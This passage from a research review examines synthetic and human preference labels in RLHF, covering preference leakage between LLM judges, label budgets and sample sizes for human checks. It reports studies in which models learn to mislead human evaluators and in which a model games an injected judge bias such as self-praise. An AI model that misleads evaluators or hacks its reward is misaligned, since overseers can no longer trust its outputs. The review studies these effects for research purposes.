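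The programming reward was synthetic. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, while true correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with them. The correlation between evaluators was 0.63. A scripted labeller can therefore reproduce a human failure if it has the same weakness, but the researchers had to watch people work to find that weakness.

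A later re-examination weakens the evidence from the question-answering task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up.

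Chandna and colleagues tested only the reward model trained on Arena votes and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied to a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to simulate evaluators with no time to check it.

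The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can become more convincing when wrong if whatever assigns its reward cannot check the facts. It is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because a model with enough information to answer correctly may learn to do so. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

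### When similar models supply the labels and the score

Circular evaluation means training a model on one language model's judgments and then scoring it with the same language model or a similar one. If the labeling model tends to choose answers with bulleted lists, the trained model learns to write lists and scores higher, whether or not people like lists.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the effect. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each set. They then compared the copies, which they call students, with the large models as judges. For each student, they calculated

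(W − M) / M

where W is the student's win rate according to the model that trained it, and M is the average of that rate and its win rate according to the other student's model. The leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, each would have won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other did. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The measure detects only disagreement between judges, so it would miss a bias they share, and a score of zero doesn't show that either judge is unbiased.

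The effect depended on how the judge was related to the source of the training data. The table gives the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

| Training data | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate | The model that wrote them | 23.6% |
| Answers to imitate, from a model that had learned from the judge | The original teacher | 19.3–22.3% |
| Answers to imitate | A model from the same series | 8.9% |
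| Answers to imitate | An older series from the same company | 2.8% |
| Preference labels only | The model that chose them | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to training on synthetic preference data. Its score of 5.2% corresponds to a win rate of about 53% to 47%, which is much smaller than the effect of imitation but large enough to reverse a close comparison between methods. Many pipelines use both kinds of data, training first on the preferred answers and then on the preferences.

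Much of the leakage came from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their stylistic habits, and the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human labels on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly chose the other one, by 17.8 percentage points. Human labels matter here because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a judge may pick its own answer out of bias or because that answer is better.

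A judge model from a different company isn't necessarily independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges tended to give higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

Circular evaluation can give results similar to those of human judges. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 both to score the answers in UltraFeedback and to judge their own models. On the same 266 pairs, those models won 67.3% of the time according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the majority of three people. People declared more ties, which explains part of the gap.

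A cheaper check is to score the same answers again with unrelated judges. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide a search for prompts and to score the result. Its method still beat a rival when judges from other model families scored the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a less clear result for a model trained and scored with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the score rose only from 0.772 to 0.795, a smaller gain than with Gemini. But the researchers generated new answers for the second judge, so the change of judge may not explain the difference.

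### Equal spending on human and synthetic labels

Circularity also affects which labels a developer should buy. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave human and synthetic labels the same budget. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $400 therefore buys about 300 human comparisons or 39,000 synthetic ones.

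An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and answers for the synthetic data, and Qwen-3-32B chose the better answer by taking the majority of 32 votes. The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then to learn from the preferences. They measured how often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

Models trained on synthetic data reached a high win rate at a budget of $200 to $400, then levelled off. At those budgets, models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 barely improved on the untrained models. With $13,000 of human labels, two of the three models beat their best synthetic-data versions on helpfulness. Banerjee and colleagues describe this budget as roughly a hundred times larger, though it is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 figure. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000,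 so models trained on human data may have caught up at a lower budget.

On summarisation, training on human labels never worked as well as training on synthetic ones. Llama 3.1's best win rate was 59% with human labels and 72% with synthetic ones. Small amounts of human data hurt Qwen 2.5, whose win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of labels.

The two main human sources for helpfulness also gave very different results. Training on HelpSteer3 improved the models steadily as the budget grew, while training on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, left all three models worse than before. Filtering SHP by topic and vote score did not close the gap. A study that used only SHP could have concluded that human labels are useless.

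These win rates come entirely from the judgments of gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, not far above guessing, so their labels are a poor standard for evaluating the model on that task.

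The judge had instructions to reject summaries longer than the original post and to ignore whether a summary sounded human-written, which may also have affected the summarisation result. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 213 for models trained on human data.

The labeller and the judge came from different companies, which reduces circularity. But the synthetic data also trained the models to imitate text written by a language model, the kind of training that produced the most leakage in Li and colleagues' experiments. The human check compared trained models with reference answers, so it doesn't show whether people prefer models trained on synthetic data to those trained on human data. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred dollars of synthetic labels can produce answers that a language-model judge rates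 highly. Annotators would have to compare answers from the two kinds of model directly to show whether the result holds for people.

### Questions that synthetic data can settle

Synthetic data can show whether a method works if preferences have a given form. For example, the experiments with constructed cycles confirm that the general preference model can reproduce a cycle that Bradley-Terry scores cannot. A failure in simulation is often more informative than a success. There is little reason to expect a method to work with people if it fails on labels that satisfy its own assumptions, but succeeding on those labels is only a minimum requirement.

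Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what a well-defined simulation can establish. They wanted to know how training exploits a bias in a language-model judge, which is hard to study when nobody knows what the judge's biases are. They therefore added one themselves:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

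The bonus was 1 if an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B on the total and tracked the clean score separately.

In six of eight runs, the training score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. On a benchmark of medical questions, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, while a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. Models also exploited a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, this happened at about step 116 for favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was much less common in them.

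Wang and colleagues can draw these conclusions because they knew the bias in advance. Their experiment doesn't show how common such biases are in real judges, or whether people share them. The clean score also comes from a language model, so it is only a reference point for quality.

Synthetic data can't show whether people's preferences have the assumed form. Simulating more comparisons won't reveal how often annotators have cyclic preferences, whether those cycles are stable, or how many people disagree with the majority. Synthetic data also can't show that people will prefer the trained model, unless separate evidence shows that the judge predicts their choices.

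### A minimal human check

The simplest check is for people to compare the final answers from two methods without knowing which method produced which answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 200 comparisons if the better method wins 60% of the time, and about 780 if it wins 55%. With 50 comparisons, the better method would have to win about 70% of the time for the same chance of detection.

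When a language-model judge does most of the scoring, people can still check its ratings against their own. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. The three researchers rated 150 responses for harmfulness without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge had rated them. The judge's agreement with the researchers was nearly as high as their agreement with each other (0.786 and 0.807, where 1 is perfect). The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used it only to track changes during training.

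Human labels are an imperfect standard, so it is important to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied its consistency tests for judges to human evaluators and found them inconsistent too, especially on complex tasks.

A study that claims to address cyclic preferences needs the repeated comparisons described earlier, in which one annotator judges every pair among three answers twice, with the order of each pair swapped the second time. If the annotator's preferences are transitive and each choice has an error rate of e, the chance that the same cycle appears both times is

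e²(1 − e)⁴ + e⁴(1 − e)²

At an error rate of 20%, which the retest of ten people suggested, this chance is 1.7%. If the annotator's preferences are truly cyclic, the chance is (1 − e)⁶ + e⁶, or 26%. If 10% of triples are truly cyclic, the researcher should see a repeated cycle in 4.2% of triples (0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 26%).

The table extends the earlier estimate of 200 triples to other cases. It shows roughly how many triples a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the excess, again at the 5% level.

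| Share of triples that are truly cyclic | Error rate of 10% | Error rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 70 | 350 |
| 20% | 30 | 120 |

Each triple takes six comparisons, so 350 triples take 2,100. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, they would cost about $2,700. Lowering the error rate saves more than any other change, so it is worth paying for clear instructions and careful annotators.

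The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. An annotator who is sure about two of the pairs but guesses between A and C has a 25% chance of producing the same cycle twice, almost as high as for someone whose preferences are cyclic. The researcher should therefore return to the triples with repeated cycles, about 15 of the 350, and ask about each pair ten more times over several sessions. An annotator who guesses between A and C has a 5% chance of choosing C at least eight times out of ten, compared with 68% for one who prefers C and errs 20% of the time.

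The follow-up adds about 450 comparisons. Some can use a reworded prompt with the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this test for detecting preferences that people make up on the spot. Even if a study of 350 triples finds no excess of repeated cycles, truly cyclic preferences could still make up a smaller share, such as 5%.
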